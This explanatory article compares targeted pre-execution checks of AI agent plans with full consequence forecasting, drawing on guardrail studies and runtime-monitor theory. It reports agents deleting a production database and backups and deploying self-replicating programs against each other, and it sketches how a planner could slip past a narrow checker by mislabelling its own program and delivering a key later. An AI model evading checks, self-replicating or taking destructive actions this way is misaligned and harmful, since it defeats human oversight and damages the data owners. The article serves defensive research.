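# Checking AI plans for specific dangerous effects instead of predicting all their consequences

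## Plans, previews and four kinds of dangerous effect

An AI agent is a program that takes actions as well as answering questions. Most agents today are large language models with tools that let them run commands, query databases, send messages and spend money. Some of these actions do irreversible damage, so engineers and safety researchers have looked for ways to check an agent's proposed actions before it carries them out. One approach is to try to predict all the consequences of a proposed action. Another is to test only for a few effects that people have already identified as dangerous, such as the loss of data with no backup.

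Separate components divide the work. The planner is the AI system that proposes a plan or a single action. The checker, which may be a program, another model or a person, examines the proposal before it runs. The proposal then reaches a gate, where it passes, stops or goes to a person for a decision. The executor carries out the steps that the checker approves.

### Where the arrangement comes from

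Computer security used this separation long before there were AI agents. OpenSSH, a widely used program for remote login, runs as a small monitor with privileges and a larger process without them, so an attacker who captures the larger process still cannot perform privileged operations. *Parallax* (Fokou, 2026) applies the idea to agents. The process that reasons cannot execute anything, and a validator in a separate process checks every tool call it requests. Fokou treats the reasoning process as fully untrusted, so he tested the design by leaving out the model and sending 280 hostile tool calls straight to the validator. In its default configuration, the validator blocked 98.9% of them with no false alarms. However, Fokou was testing his own software on a fixed set of attacks, and a planner free to invent new ones would be harder to block.

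In AI safety, the arrangement has a different origin. Much early writing pictured a single powerful agent that forms its own goals, plans in private and then acts, perhaps against human opposition. Eric Drexler, in *The Open Agency Model* (2023), argued that nobody has to build such an agent. Generative models can produce many alternative plans on request, most of which are discarded. Other models critique the plans and help people choose among them, and task-specific agents then carry out the chosen plan in increments, under a schedule and a budget. Because other components have to act on the plan, the planner must write it down in a form they can interpret, and a checker can read it too. Drexler adds that a poorly explained plan is a good candidate for rejection.

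He also notes that the model describes roles, not the systems that fill them. One very capable AI model could do the planning, the criticism and the execution, each in a separate run. The sequel, *Role Architectures*, argues that, for safety, a designer therefore needs a model to behave acceptably in a particular role, with designated inputs and a limited set of actions, rather than to behave well under all possible circumstances.

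David Dalrymple, who writes as davidad, had already published a more ambitious version in December 2022, in *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*. Kolly and Segerie write in *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment* that its name and many of its high-level ideas came from Drexler. In davidad's version, one part of the system would learn a world model (a model that predicts the next state of an environment after an action) and record what people want, another would use that model to plan, and a third would act in real time. Before anything ran, an algorithm would try to prove limits on what the plan could do according to the world model.

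The scheme called for an enormous world model but only a short list of things to check. Davidad conjectured that there is a set of features people can understand that, if all kept near zero, would make an existential catastrophe very unlikely. Kolly and Segerie repeat his analogy that a person who knows nothing about music can still be confident that a concert will not damage anyone's hearing if the sound stays below 80 decibels. They also warn that a partial safeguard like this might work for a few weeks but could be risky to rely on for decades.

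In March 2024 davidad marked the draft as largely outdated and pointed readers to Safeguarded AI, a programme he was then directing at ARIA, a British government agency that funds speculative research. The new programme centred on a "gatekeeper", which *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024) defined as an AI that would "fully understand" an autonomous AI's actions in the world and their consequences, and would hold that system to agreed specifications. The gatekeeper is no longer central. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), davidad explained that general-purpose models were improving so fast that many of the abilities the programme had meant to fund would probably arrive anyway. The second version of the thesis, Ammann's *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), moves £18 million into tools for mathematical verification and takes cybersecurity as its first application. Ammann, who now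 directs the programme, attributes the change to the pace of AI progress and the fading prospect of international agreement on gatekeepers, not to a finding that a gatekeeper cannot work.

A much simpler form of this arrangement is already in a consumer product. Google's Chrome browser has an agent that shops and fills in forms, and because it reads web pages, an attacker can hijack it by planting text on a page. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes a second model that reviews each action the planner proposes. This critic sees only metadata about the action and none of the page, so the page cannot corrupt it directly. Parker writes that it has less context than the planner but "a simpler job", which is to approve or reject the action. That still requires a broad judgment about whether the action serves the user's goal. Chrome also runs a much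 narrower check. Because a web address can carry private data out in its text, a fixed rule lets the model write only known, public addresses.

### A database move in six steps

A hypothetical example illustrates the difference between broad and narrow checks. A company asks an agent to move its customer database to its cloud provider's data centres in another part of the world. The agent proposes to read the customer table, rent 40 servers there, copy the data to them, install its own agent program on them and give that program a key, email a sample of the data to an outside contractor, and delete the old table.

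Four effect classes, or named kinds of dangerous effect, are relevant to this plan. An irreversible action is one after which nobody has a practical way to restore the earlier state. Egress means data or connections leaving the system the agent works in. Resource acquisition means gaining computing power, money, accounts or access rights that the agent did not have before. Self-replication means the plan would leave another working copy of the agent running somewhere. A checker that has to return yes or no needs stricter definitions than these.

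Capability tests give concrete examples of the last two classes. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, lists tasks such as opening an account with Amazon's cloud service, with simulated email and text-message verification, and passing an identity check using a fabricated selfie and a matching fake ID. For replication, an agent has to deploy copies of itself across a network of machines, and the testers then check whether a copy can do the same.

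| Step | Effect class | Harmless if authorised? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Read the customer table | None | Yes |
| 2. Rent 40 servers | Resource acquisition | Yes, within the number and cost that the owner approved |
| 3. Copy the data there | Egress | Yes, if the owner chose the destination |
| 4. Install its own agent program and give it a key | Self-replication; through the key, also resource acquisition | The move does not require it, so approval of the move does not cover it |
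| 5. Email a sample to an outside contractor | Egress; also irreversible, since nobody can recall the data | Only if the owner approved this recipient and this data |
| 6. Delete the old table | Irreversible | Only if a complete copy exists and someone has tested it |

An effect class describes what a step does, not whether it is wrong. The company asked for its data to be moved elsewhere, so any migration will trigger the egress test at step 3, and the gate must then compare the destination with the one the owner named. For the deletion at step 6, authorisation determines who is to blame, but it doesn't prevent the loss of the customers' records if the copy is faulty.

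The checker's task also depends on whether it receives the whole plan or one action at a time. Reading the table is harmless by itself and belongs to none of the four classes, but it supplies the data that the email later gives away. A checker that receives all six steps can connect the two, while one that examines single actions needs some record of where the email's data came from.

Parts of this plan resemble real events. In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that one call to the cloud provider's interface removed both the database and its backups, and that the outage lasted 30 hours. The agent had found an access token with blanket permissions, and the founder says the provider's interface required no confirmation,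 so nothing checked the call before it ran. Particle.news' *Claude-Powered Agent Wipes PocketOS Production Database and Backups* notes that the provider later restored the data from off-site copies. Whether the deletion was irreversible therefore depended on copies the call could not reach, which a checker could not have determined from the command alone.

Step 4 resembles what happened in an experiment that Anthropic published in August 2026, though it may look like the contrived step. Three copies of Anthropic's Claude model, each on its own virtual machine, were assigned to move the same shared program into a different programming language, but their instructions conflicted. According to SecurityWeek's *Conflicting Test Goals Pushed Claude Agents to Deploy Self-Replicating Malware*, the agents ended up using self-replicating programs against one another during this nominally routine migration.

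### Forecasting the whole plan or testing for named effects

Full consequence prediction means forecasting all the important results of a plan and judging them together. For the database move, this kind of checker would have to work out whether the contractor will keep the sample safe, what the installed program will do over the coming months, whether a forgotten billing system still reads the old table, and how customers will react if the service goes down for a day. It would then have to weigh all this against the benefits.

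One way to make the judgement manageable is to compress it into a single probability of harm. The guardrail in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) estimates how likely a candidate action is to lead to harmful or otherwise unacceptable consequences, and can block the action if the estimate crosses a threshold. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) refines the rule by comparing the output with silence. Let H be the harmful event and let logit(p) stand for ln(p / (1 − p)), the logarithm of the odds. The guardrail withholds an output when

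logit P(H if released) − logit P(H if withheld) ≥ α,

where α is a threshold that the operator sets conservatively, to allow for errors in the estimates. If releasing an output would raise the chance of harm from 1% to 2%, the left-hand side is about 0.70. The comparison avoids charging a plan with harm that would have happened anyway, but it presupposes that doing nothing is reasonably safe, and the paper accepts that the threshold needs separate analysis where it is not. A database left in a failing data centre would be such a case. For actions, the paper adds, the guardrail also needs a cautious default to fall back on.

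A targeted preview tests, before execution, whether a plan would produce an effect in one effect class. Four previews could cover the migration. They would check whether the plan would delete data that has no tested copy, send data to a destination the owner has not listed, exceed the approved number or cost of rented servers, or start the agent's own program on another machine. These checks require the text of the plan and a few facts about the company's systems, but no guesses about how the contractor will behave.

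A targeted preview can still use prediction. A checker might simulate step 6 in a copy of the environment and test only whether the deleted rows can be restored. The simulation could be wrong about server load or the size of the bill without affecting the preview, whereas the same errors might lead a full forecast to the wrong verdict on the plan. How much this difference matters in practice depends on how well current models forecast, which has to be measured.

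### Two open questions

A planner that is more capable than its checker might get around a narrow check. It could get step 4 approved by describing its agent program as a monitoring utility and having the key arrive a day later in a configuration file. A checker that relies on the planner's description would then find nothing wrong. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) uses a fixed program as a guard that admits or refuses each action before it runs. This guard is meant for agents that blunder or hallucinate, and the paper leaves agents that game the check to a sandbox, an enclosed environment that limits what a program can reach.

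*Trustworthy agentic lunar robotics* (2026) takes the opposite approach and proves that, whatever planner is used, the robot never starts an irreversible action unless the action's preconditions hold. The proof doesn't depend on the planner because the checker updates its picture of the world only from physical measurements, never from the planner's reports. It does require that the measurements are accurate and that the world doesn't change between the last reading and the action. This suggests that the gap in ability between planner and checker matters less than where the checker gets its information. A robot's instruments can confirm that a part is in place, but it is less obvious what instrument would confirm that a program on a rented server is a copy of the agent.

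The other question concerns harm outside the named classes. Suppose the copying in step 3 truncates long customer names without warning, or the new region lies in a country where the company cannot legally keep such records. All four previews can work perfectly and still miss the harm, because it comes through an unchecked channel, a route to harm that no preview in use tests for. The obvious remedy is a longer list. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) proves a limit on one version of this remedy, a finite blocklist, which lists what to refuse and permits everything else. For any non-trivial set of programs that share a dangerous behaviour, no finite blocklist catches every member, because the set is infinite. Nor can any algorithm block all the members and nothing else.

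The theorem is about lists of programs, not lists of effects, so it does not rule out a preview that tests for an effect by a general rule. It also does not rule out a checker that stops every dangerous program along with some harmless ones. An allowlist, which permits only what is on it, will stop some harmless programs. If the company's list held only reading, renting and copying, it would stop the agent program and the email, along with any other kind of step that nobody had thought to forbid. But it would block the legitimate deletion at the end of the move, and the faulty copy would still pass because copying is on the list.

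## Deciding whether to forecast everything or test for named effects

A checker that forecasts the outcome of the database move could catch the truncated customer names even if nobody had listed truncation as a danger. This is the main attraction of predicting all consequences. Its value depends on how well current models forecast and whether good forecasts lead to safer actions, both of which researchers measured in 2026.

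### How a forecasting guardrail works

*SafePred* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) introduces a forecasting guardrail for agents that operate a computer through its screen. In one of its examples, an agent trying to get a Python project running decides to change the version of Python that the operating system relies on. The project then runs, but the change can break the package manager and other essential services, and the repair may require reinstalling the system.

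SafePred checks an agent's proposed action before the agent takes it. A language model serves as the world model. It receives a description of the screen, the proposed action, the user's task, the current plan, the last few steps and a set of safety rules, and writes two predictions in ordinary language. The short-term prediction describes what will change on the screen. The long-term prediction describes the effect on the task, including any obstacle that the agent could not later undo. The same model then lists the rules that the predicted outcome would break, and a fixed formula turns that list into a risk score. If the score does not exceed a threshold, the action goes ahead. Otherwise, the model explains the danger to the planner, which revises its plan and proposes another action, up to a set number of attempts.

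SafePred makes its long-term prediction in a single judgement. Chen and colleagues chose not to simulate every later step because they consider such simulations unreliable when the screen can change unexpectedly. SafePred also checks the forecast only against written rules, so it is not a pure case of full consequence prediction. However, one of those rules is very broad and requires every action to serve the user's task.

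With GPT-4o as the planner, SafePred raised the share of tasks in which the agent obeyed the rules from 87% to 99% on OS-Harm, a benchmark of computer tasks. On WASP, where attackers plant instructions in web pages, the share rose from 54.8% to 97.6%. The agent also finished more tasks on both benchmarks, but on OS-Harm token use nearly doubled and the time taken roughly tripled. There is less evidence that SafePred prevents delayed harm, which is the reason for forecasting. Chen and colleagues picked out 44 OS-Harm tasks with long-term risks, and the agent already obeyed the rules in 93.2% of them without SafePred. Adding SafePred raised this to 100%, a gain of three tasks.

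*DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) makes its forecasts in numbers rather than in writing. Its guardrail converts each step into a list of numbers, which a small recurrent network uses to update a fixed-size summary of the agent's behaviour. Given a proposed action, the network predicts what the summary would become. From that prediction it estimates the probability that the action is itself hazardous and how near the agent is to a hazard. The researchers trained the nearness estimate with targets of 1 for the hazardous step and the step before it, about 0.51 for two steps before the hazard, and about 0.26 for three steps before. The guardrail then passes, holds or blocks the action, using thresholds set from safe runs so that only a chosen share of those runs would set off an alarm.

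On SafetyDrift, a benchmark whose runs drift into a violation over several steps, DreamGuard intervened in 96.3% of unsafe runs and 3.7% of safe ones. These percentages match 26 of 27 unsafe runs and 1 of 27 safe ones, so the test was probably small. DreamGuard's training data also came from the same benchmark. On three other benchmarks, which mostly contain immediate hazards, DreamGuard missed about a quarter of unsafe runs and had false-alarm rates between 9.8% and 29.4%. Its checks averaged about 25 milliseconds each, compared with 7 to 19 seconds for SafePred in the same tests.

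SafePred did badly in those tests. On SafetyDrift, it flagged 44.4% of safe runs but only 37% of unsafe ones. Lin and colleagues were testing a competitor's system outside the screen-based tasks it was designed for, which may explain much of its poor performance. Even so, an owner cannot assume that a guardrail's published figures will hold in a new setting.

Lin and colleagues also tested their system with parts removed. On ASSE-Security, a benchmark of data leaks, stolen credentials and similar attacks, they scored the agent's current state instead of its predicted next state. The system caught almost as many unsafe runs (76.1% against 77.2%), but its false-alarm rate rose from 9.8% to 25.4%, so looking one step ahead helped mainly by reducing false alarms. Without training on labelled hazards, the share of unsafe runs caught fell to 64.1%, and the share interrupted before the first hazardous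 step fell from 34.8% to 9.8%.

General skill at prediction is not enough. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Towards Safe World Models* that a model that predicts only what a task requires may leave out facts that matter for safety. For example, a world model trained to predict whether database moves succeed could be very accurate and still represent nothing about who can read the data on the new servers.

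### What happens when agents must obey the forecast

Comparing whole guardrails does not show how much of the benefit comes from the forecasts, so Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran the same planners under three arrangements in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*. In the first, the planner had no outside forecast. In the second, it could request a forecast and was free to ignore it. In the third, which follows SafePred, a gate based on the forecast checked every eligible action and sent blocked actions back for revision. The planner and the world model were normally the same underlying model.

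The researchers used two simulated environments. HarnessAudit has digital office workflows with limits on tools, resources and the flow of information, and IS-Bench has household tasks. Each cell in the table gives the results with no forecast, an optional forecast and an enforced forecast, in that order. Safety adherence is a score from 0 to 100 that falls as the agent breaches its limits. Safe success is the percentage of household runs in which the agent finished the task and passed the safety checks.

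| Planner | Safety adherence, workflows | Task completion, workflows | Safe success, household |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 / 73.4 / 85.1 | 83.6 / 84.4 / 82.4 | 23.0 / 24.2 / 22.4 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 / 70.1 / 72.2 | 88.1 / 88.2 / 88.2 | 20.4 / 20.0 / 33.0 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 / 62.5 / 74.5 | 85.7 / 84.2 / 77.3 | 28.3 / 28.9 / 21.2 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 / 75.1 / 78.3 | 89.8 / 83.3 / 85.2 | 27.5 / 22.0 / 26.0 |

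In the workflows, enforced forecasts raised safety adherence for all four planners, by 2.7 to 10.1 points, but two of the planners completed clearly less work. In the household tasks, enforcement helped Gemini-3.7-Flash considerably, while the other three planners had fewer safe successes than they had without any forecast. Enforcement also increased mean token use per workflow task from about 135,000 to 850,000, or 6.3 times as many, and household tasks used about 3.2 times as many tokens.

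Optional forecasts achieved little. Planners asked for one in 25% to 47% of workflow runs. They nearly always changed their next action afterwards, but at most 20% of the recorded cases were corrections from unsafe to safe. Some planners treated a favourable forecast as permission. In one run, the planner requested a forecast before filing a compliance report, received a risk score of zero and filed the report as drafted. The benchmark recorded a breach of an access rule.

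Replacing the planner's own forecasts with another model's did not help either. With Qwen3.5-27B as the planner, its own forecasts improved adherence by 8.3 points, while enforced forecasts from Gemini-3.7-Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash improved it by only 2.7 and 3.7 points.

Zhao and colleagues then tampered with the forecasts. The harshest test inverted them, so that the gate blocked actions the world model predicted to be safe and admitted those it predicted to be dangerous. Safety adherence for Qwen3.5-27B rose to 90.1, while task completion fell sharply to 13.7. Gemini-3.7-Flash scored 100 for safety and 4.7 for completion. This is probably because most proposed actions are harmless, so an inverted gate stops most of the work, and an agent that does almost nothing breaks few rules. A safety score is therefore uninformative without the completion score.

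In a milder test, the gate kept its original verdict but the planner received unrelated text instead of the explanation. Adherence for Qwen3.5-27B rose by 3.5 points and completion fell by 10.5. Zhao and colleagues read this as a sign that safety gains need not come from the content of the forecast. But the verdict is part of that content, and the gate could still stop the same actions as before. The planner no longer had the advice on how to finish the job safely, which would explain the fall in completion. For Gemini-3.7-Flash, both scores fell.

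The researchers also replaced forecasting with a sandbox test. They ran each proposed action in a separate copy of the environment, checked the outcome and passed the result to the planner and the gate. For Gemini-3.7-Flash, safety adherence rose from 72.2 with ordinary enforced forecasts to 82.4, and completion rose slightly. The other two planners scored about the same on safety as they had with forecasts. All three still had violations. A sandbox run can show what one action does from the current state, within the limits of the available safety checks, but a later action can still cause harm.

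Another weakness is that the predicted risk can fall below the blocking threshold while the hazard remains. In a simulated household run, an agent proposed pouring water from a kettle into a mug beside a live power strip. The gate blocked the action, and the world model recommended switching off the strip. The simulation did not allow this, so the agent proposed pouring again. This time the world model rated the risk at 0.45, below the threshold of 0.7, even though its output still described the strip as live. The gate allowed the action, and the run failed its safety check.

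### How errors grow with the length of a plan

Zhao and colleagues tested the forecasts separately, on recorded runs. They asked each model whether the current action, or a particular later one, would break a rule, looking up to six actions ahead in workflows and three in household tasks. They measured recall, the share of risky actions that the model flagged. For several models, recall dropped sharply after the first action while overall accuracy stayed fairly steady.

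Accuracy can stay high while recall falls because most actions are harmless. Suppose that 10 actions in 100 are risky and a model flags four of them, with no false alarms. It is right 94 times in 100 but misses 60% of the risky actions. The drop in recall had exceptions, since one model's direct forecasts kept fairly stable recall and some household results recovered at later steps. The test was also harder than checking a written plan, because the model had to guess the agent's next actions as well as their consequences. A checker that can see all six steps of the database move only has to predict the consequences.

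Even with a written plan, errors accumulate. Suppose that a world model predicts each step correctly with probability p, that its errors are independent, and that a single error spoils the forecast. The probability of getting all t steps right is then p^t. With 95% accuracy and 20 steps,

0.95^20 ≈ 0.36.

A model that is right on 95% of steps would therefore get a whole 20-step plan right only about 36% of the time, and the six-step database move about 74% of the time. To get a 20-step plan right 90% of the time, it would need about 99.5% accuracy on each step.

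In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) apply the same formula to agents that carry out long tasks. They note that it assumes constant accuracy, independent errors and no self-correction, but their experiments contradict the first two assumptions. When they planted mistakes in a language model's earlier answers, it made more mistakes later, and using a larger model did not solve the problem. Models that reason at length before answering did not show this effect.

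Errors also persist inside world models. In *Long-Horizon Textual World Modeling through Structured Reasoning*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2026) inserted a false loss of $5,000 a week into a model's description of a simulated company, then had the model predict up to ten steps ahead. When a model used each prediction as the input to the next, its score fell by 8 to 14 points out of 100, depending on how many steps ahead it predicted. When a model with further training wrote out all the changes in one pass, its score fell by 1.7 points on average.

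This kind of dependence can improve on the 36%, because for a given average accuracy, errors that cluster in a few forecasts leave more of the others entirely correct. But the bad forecasts may be wrong from the first mistake onwards, and if that mistake is in the starting description, running the forecast several times and taking a vote will not remove it.

As *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) explains, a planner that optimises against an imperfect model may choose plans that look good only because the model is wrong about them. A model that is 95% accurate on ordinary plans could therefore be much less accurate on the plans a capable planner selects.

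Better methods and fresh observations both improve forecasts. In the simulated company, GPT-5.2's score fell from 92.7 one step ahead to 69.5 ten steps ahead, while the one-pass model of Wang and colleagues fell from 93.8 to 81.7. In *From Word to World*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) had agents work inside a language model's simulation of an online shop, then replayed their actions in the actual shop environment. GPT-4o's replayed actions succeeded 56% as often as GPT-4o did when it worked in the shop directly. The figure rose to nearly 100% when the simulation began from real search results.

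A targeted preview whose answer depends on only a few facts avoids much of this accumulation, but its false alarms accumulate in the same way. If a test has a 5% chance of wrongly stopping each harmless step, independently of the other steps, it would interrupt 64% of harmless 20-step plans at least once.

### The nearest thing to a direct comparison

A literature search found no experiment that compared full forecasts with targeted previews using the same planner and tasks. The nearest evidence is in the appendices of Zhao and colleagues, who varied the information they gave the forecaster. It received the full rules for the task, rules extracted from training examples or, in the household tasks only, general safety guidance. For example, general guidance might call for checking that objects are stable, while the full rules would specify the object and where it has to stand.

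In the household tasks, high accuracy coincided with poor recall, particularly when the forecaster was given only extracted rules or general guidance. The full rules could improve recall and help the forecaster identify which requirement was at stake, though they did not always give the highest overall accuracy. In the workflows, Qwen3.5-27B had the best recall on the current action when it used the full rules and forecast directly. Recall was lower at later steps with every set of rules. Zhao and colleagues present these results as curves and give no overall figure for the size of the effect.

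This supports telling a checker exactly what to look for. It does not show that a set of narrow tests would outperform a forecast, because the forecaster always had the same broad task of judging whether an action was risky. The scoring also used the benchmark's specific rules in every condition, so a forecaster with general guidance lost marks for overlooking requirements it had not been given.

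Prediction can also serve a narrow purpose. Li and colleagues had agents simulate only the checkout in their online shop, since a purchase ends the task and the agent cannot reverse it. If the simulation predicted failure, the agent kept shopping. With up to two checks, all seven agents completed more tasks. GPT-4o's completion rate rose from 29.4% to 32.4%, and GPT-4-turbo's from 17.7% to 33.3%. Allowing more checks did not steadily improve results. The experiment measured successful shopping, not safety, and did not compare these checks with a full forecast, but it shows that even an imperfect world model can be useful at a single irreversible step.

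### What a forecast might catch that a list would miss

Some harm develops through steps that look routine. Lin and colleagues describe an agent that finds an internal file, moves it to a workspace folder and later creates a public link to it. An egress preview could stop the last step if it had a record of what was in the folder. A forecast could flag the danger sooner. On SafetyDrift, DreamGuard intervened before the first hazardous action in 96.3% of unsafe runs, on average 3.6 steps ahead. On ASSE-Security, where the hazards are more immediate, it did so in only 34.8%.

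The Python example is harder to catch with a list of named effects, because the agent sends no data out, acquires no resources and makes no copy of itself. A preview for irreversible actions would catch the change only if its designer had thought to include system settings as well as deleted files. A forecaster that accounts for what depends on the system's version of Python could identify the problem even if system settings weren't on the list.

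Chen and colleagues report a minor case of this. An agent kept repeating an action that had no effect, and none of their rules mentioned loops. The world model predicted that another repetition would change nothing and flagged the action under the broad rule about serving the user's task. But they also found that vague rules make it hard for the model to distinguish a real danger from harmless information on the screen.

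Nobody has measured how often this would work for serious harm. In the tests by Zhao and colleagues, the correct answers come from the benchmark's own safety rules, so whether a forecaster notices a harm outside those rules doesn't affect its score. Chen and colleagues add that existing benchmarks mostly test for immediate violations and include little delayed or cumulative harm. Current tests therefore largely leave out the ability on which the strongest argument for forecasting depends.

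### Conditions that favour each choice

Targeted previews are better when people can name the harm in advance and a checker can test for it by inspecting available facts. If a plan deletes the old customer table, for example, the checker only has to confirm that a tested copy exists. The effect being checked must still be defined more narrowly than "harm", because no algorithm can decide for every possible program whether it will do harm. Targeted previews are also better when plans are long, or when a capable planner might find a plan that the world model wrongly predicts is safe.

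Forecasting is more promising over short horizons in environments with stable rules. The world models that Li and colleagues trained predicted the next state exactly in more than 99% of cases in a household game, but in under 80% in an online shop and about 49% for the outputs of software tools. Before relying on forecasts, an owner should measure their recall on the tasks in question, as far ahead as the decision requires. Forecasts are most worthwhile where harm tends to build up through steps that look innocent, or where the work is too varied for anyone to write an adequate list of effects to test for.

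An owner can also use both at one gate, provided a forecast can stop an action or refer it to a person but can never overrule a failed preview. Mistakes in the forecast might then waste time and leave tasks unfinished, but they would not let through anything a preview had caught. In the household run with the kettle, a fixed test for pouring water beside live equipment would have blocked the second attempt as well as the first, because the power strip was still on.

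## Defining a dangerous effect so that a checker can decide it

A fixed test for pouring water beside live equipment works because people can agree on what would trigger it. Most worries are vaguer. An owner might tell an agent not to lose any data, or to do nothing harmful. A program cannot apply either instruction until someone decides which observations would violate it.

### From a worry to a rule

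To turn a worry into a rule, the owner has to decide what to protect, which event counts, how much of it to allow, over what period, and what the checker may assume about its surroundings. The table shows these choices for the last step of the database move, along with an attempt to make them for "do nothing harmful".

| Decision | "Delete the old table" | "Do nothing harmful" |
|---|---|---|
| Protected thing | Every row in the old customer table | Anyone and anything |
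| Event | Any command that removes or overwrites those rows, or the storage that holds them | Any action, and perhaps any failure to act |
| Threshold | A single row with no identical row in a tested copy | No agreed amount |
| Time window | The copy passed its test within the last 24 hours, and the old table has not changed since | No limit, since harm may appear years later |
| Assumptions | Every such command passes through the gate, and the agent cannot alter the copy or the test results | Whatever a forecast of the world would need |

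A short program can apply the rule in the middle column: it blocks the command unless the test record is recent, complete and newer than the last change to the table. The right-hand column doesn't specify anything the program could look up.

Small choices in the definition determine what the rule will miss. A test that only counts rows would pass a copy with truncated customer names, but comparing the contents of each row would catch the error. The copy must also be stored where the command can't affect it, unlike the backups that PocketOS lost.

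The event is often the hardest part to define. In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider discusses a rule against sending messages after reading a file. He points out that a system may offer many ways to send a message, some of them deep inside it, and that the definition of "send" has to include them all. Deletion has the same problem, because an agent can destroy data by dropping a table, overwriting every row with blanks, shortening how long the provider keeps the data, or closing the account that pays for the storage.

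Some rules look exact but contain a vague term. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, considers an assistant that sends email and makes payments. One rule caps the total paid to any recipient in a day, which a program can check by adding up the payments. The same kind of rule would limit the number of rented servers. Another rule forbids emailing personal information to anyone who is not on an approved list. A program can easily check the list, but only a fallible judge can decide whether a text contains personal information. When Ray added to the text a short note claiming an administrator's approval, the miss rates of eight of the eleven models tested as judges rose by 20 to 60 percentage points.

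The database owner can avoid this judgement by forbidding any email to an unlisted address once the agent has read the customer table. This rule will stop some harmless emails, but a note about an administrator's approval cannot change its result. The facts a rule relies on must still come from a trustworthy source. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) warns that rules that draw finer distinctions, using timing and the relations between events, can depend on parts of the trace that an attacker can write.

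### What a monitor can enforce

A gate that receives one action at a time is a kind of monitor, a program that watches another program run and halts it before a forbidden step. Schneider proved that a monitor can enforce only safety properties if it watches a single run and can do nothing except halt it. A safety property is a rule whose every violation can be seen at a definite point in the trace, the ordered record of steps in one run. Nothing the program does after that point can make the run acceptable again.

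In symbols, let P be the set of traces that a rule allows, and let σ[..i] be the first i steps of a trace σ. P is a safety property if, for every σ outside P, there is some i such that

σ[..i]τ ∉ P for every possible continuation τ.

The theorem follows from the monitor's limits. It observes only one run, so it must judge that run without comparing it to others. It has no information about future steps, and the program might stop at any moment, so it must reject an unacceptable partial run even if later steps could repair it. It must also make any rejection after a finite number of steps. A rule that the monitor can enforce within these limits is a safety property.

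The rule against sending after reading qualifies. A monitor for it needs only two states. It starts in the first state, moves to the second when the program reads a file, and blocks every send from then on. The deletion rule also qualifies, because the breach occurs at the moment the agent removes a row that has no tested copy.

"The agent must eventually delete the old table" does not qualify. The agent could always delete the table later, so no partial trace proves a violation. A deadline would make violations detectable, but a monitor still could not enforce the rule because, as Schneider noted, halting a program does not stop time from passing.

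*Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) turns this observation into an exact condition. It separates actions that a monitor can prevent from actions that it can only observe, such as the tick of a clock. A monitor can enforce a rule that nobody may log in for three time units after a failure, because it can observe the failure, count the ticks and refuse any login until enough time has passed. It cannot enforce a rule that every request must lead to a delivery within three time units, although both rules are safety properties. The violation happens at a tick, which the monitor cannot refuse, and the monitor cannot make the delivery itself.

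Basin and colleagues prove that a monitor can enforce a rule exactly when three conditions hold. Every violation must result from a step the monitor could have refused, a program must be able to decide whether any given partial trace is still acceptable, and a system that has not yet done anything must comply with the rule.

These conditions affect how an owner should word a rule. Forty rented servers cost more the longer they run, so an agent that has rented them can break the rule "spend no more than $5,000" without taking any further action. An enforceable version would block the rental of any server without an automatic shutdown time that keeps the largest possible bill within that limit. Likewise, a disk failure can break the rule "a copy must always exist". A gate can't block a disk failure, but it can block a deletion when the latest test did not find a good copy.

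Schneider's result also implies that several previews can be combined. If each monitor enforces its own safety property, running them together enforces all the properties. Different people can therefore write the four tests for the database move, and the tests can sit in different parts of the system.

### Why information flow is different

An egress check is usually meant to stop an outsider from learning something about the customers. That requirement concerns information flow and is not a safety property. Whether a message reveals a secret depends partly on what the agent would have sent if the secret had been different, and a single run does not record that.

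*Local Allow, Global Deny* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a scheduling assistant that may tell colleagues which slots in a calendar are free, but not why the others are busy. Suppose Tuesday and Thursday are both free, and the assistant offers Tuesday when a certain busy slot is a confidential interview and Thursday when it is an ordinary meeting. Each offer is harmless by itself, but anyone who knows the pattern can work out from the offer whether there is an interview.

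The rule compares pairs of runs. If two runs have the same public inputs and the same free slots, they must produce the same disclosures. A run always agrees with itself, so no single run can break the rule. Pandey and colleagues conclude that a monitor that checks one run at a time and never raises a false alarm will detect none of these violations. They also tested nine language models on such cases. The models approved almost every action when they judged it separately, but flagged the violation when they were given both runs together.

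Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, illustrate the difference in another way. Suppose a system outputs 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit, choosing among them at random. Its possible outputs are the same whatever the secret is. If the system is restricted so that it always outputs the secret, it leaks, even though the original system could have produced every remaining run. Removing runs can never break a safety property, so the rule against leaking the secret cannot be a safety property. Clarkson and Schneider call rules about whole sets of runs hyperproperties.

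Several substitutes exist, each with a drawback. A tester can run the agent on two versions of the data and compare its messages, but if the agent behaves partly at random, this gives only statistical evidence. A monitor can block every message after the agent has read a secret, or follow labelled data through the system, though both methods cause some false alarms. The owner can also keep the secret from the agent. *Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms* (Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider, 2006) shows that no monitor can enforce a rule that a program must behave as if a certain file did not exist, but that modifying the program to leave the file out of its directory listings does enforce it. For the scheduling assistant, this would mean supplying a calendar that shows free and busy slots without the reasons.

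An egress preview can use a simpler rule, such as "open no connection to an unlisted destination". This is a safety property, and a gate can enforce it. But it does not prevent every leak, because an agent could still reveal a customer's debts through the wording or timing of permitted messages.

### Whether a checker can recognise every harmful program

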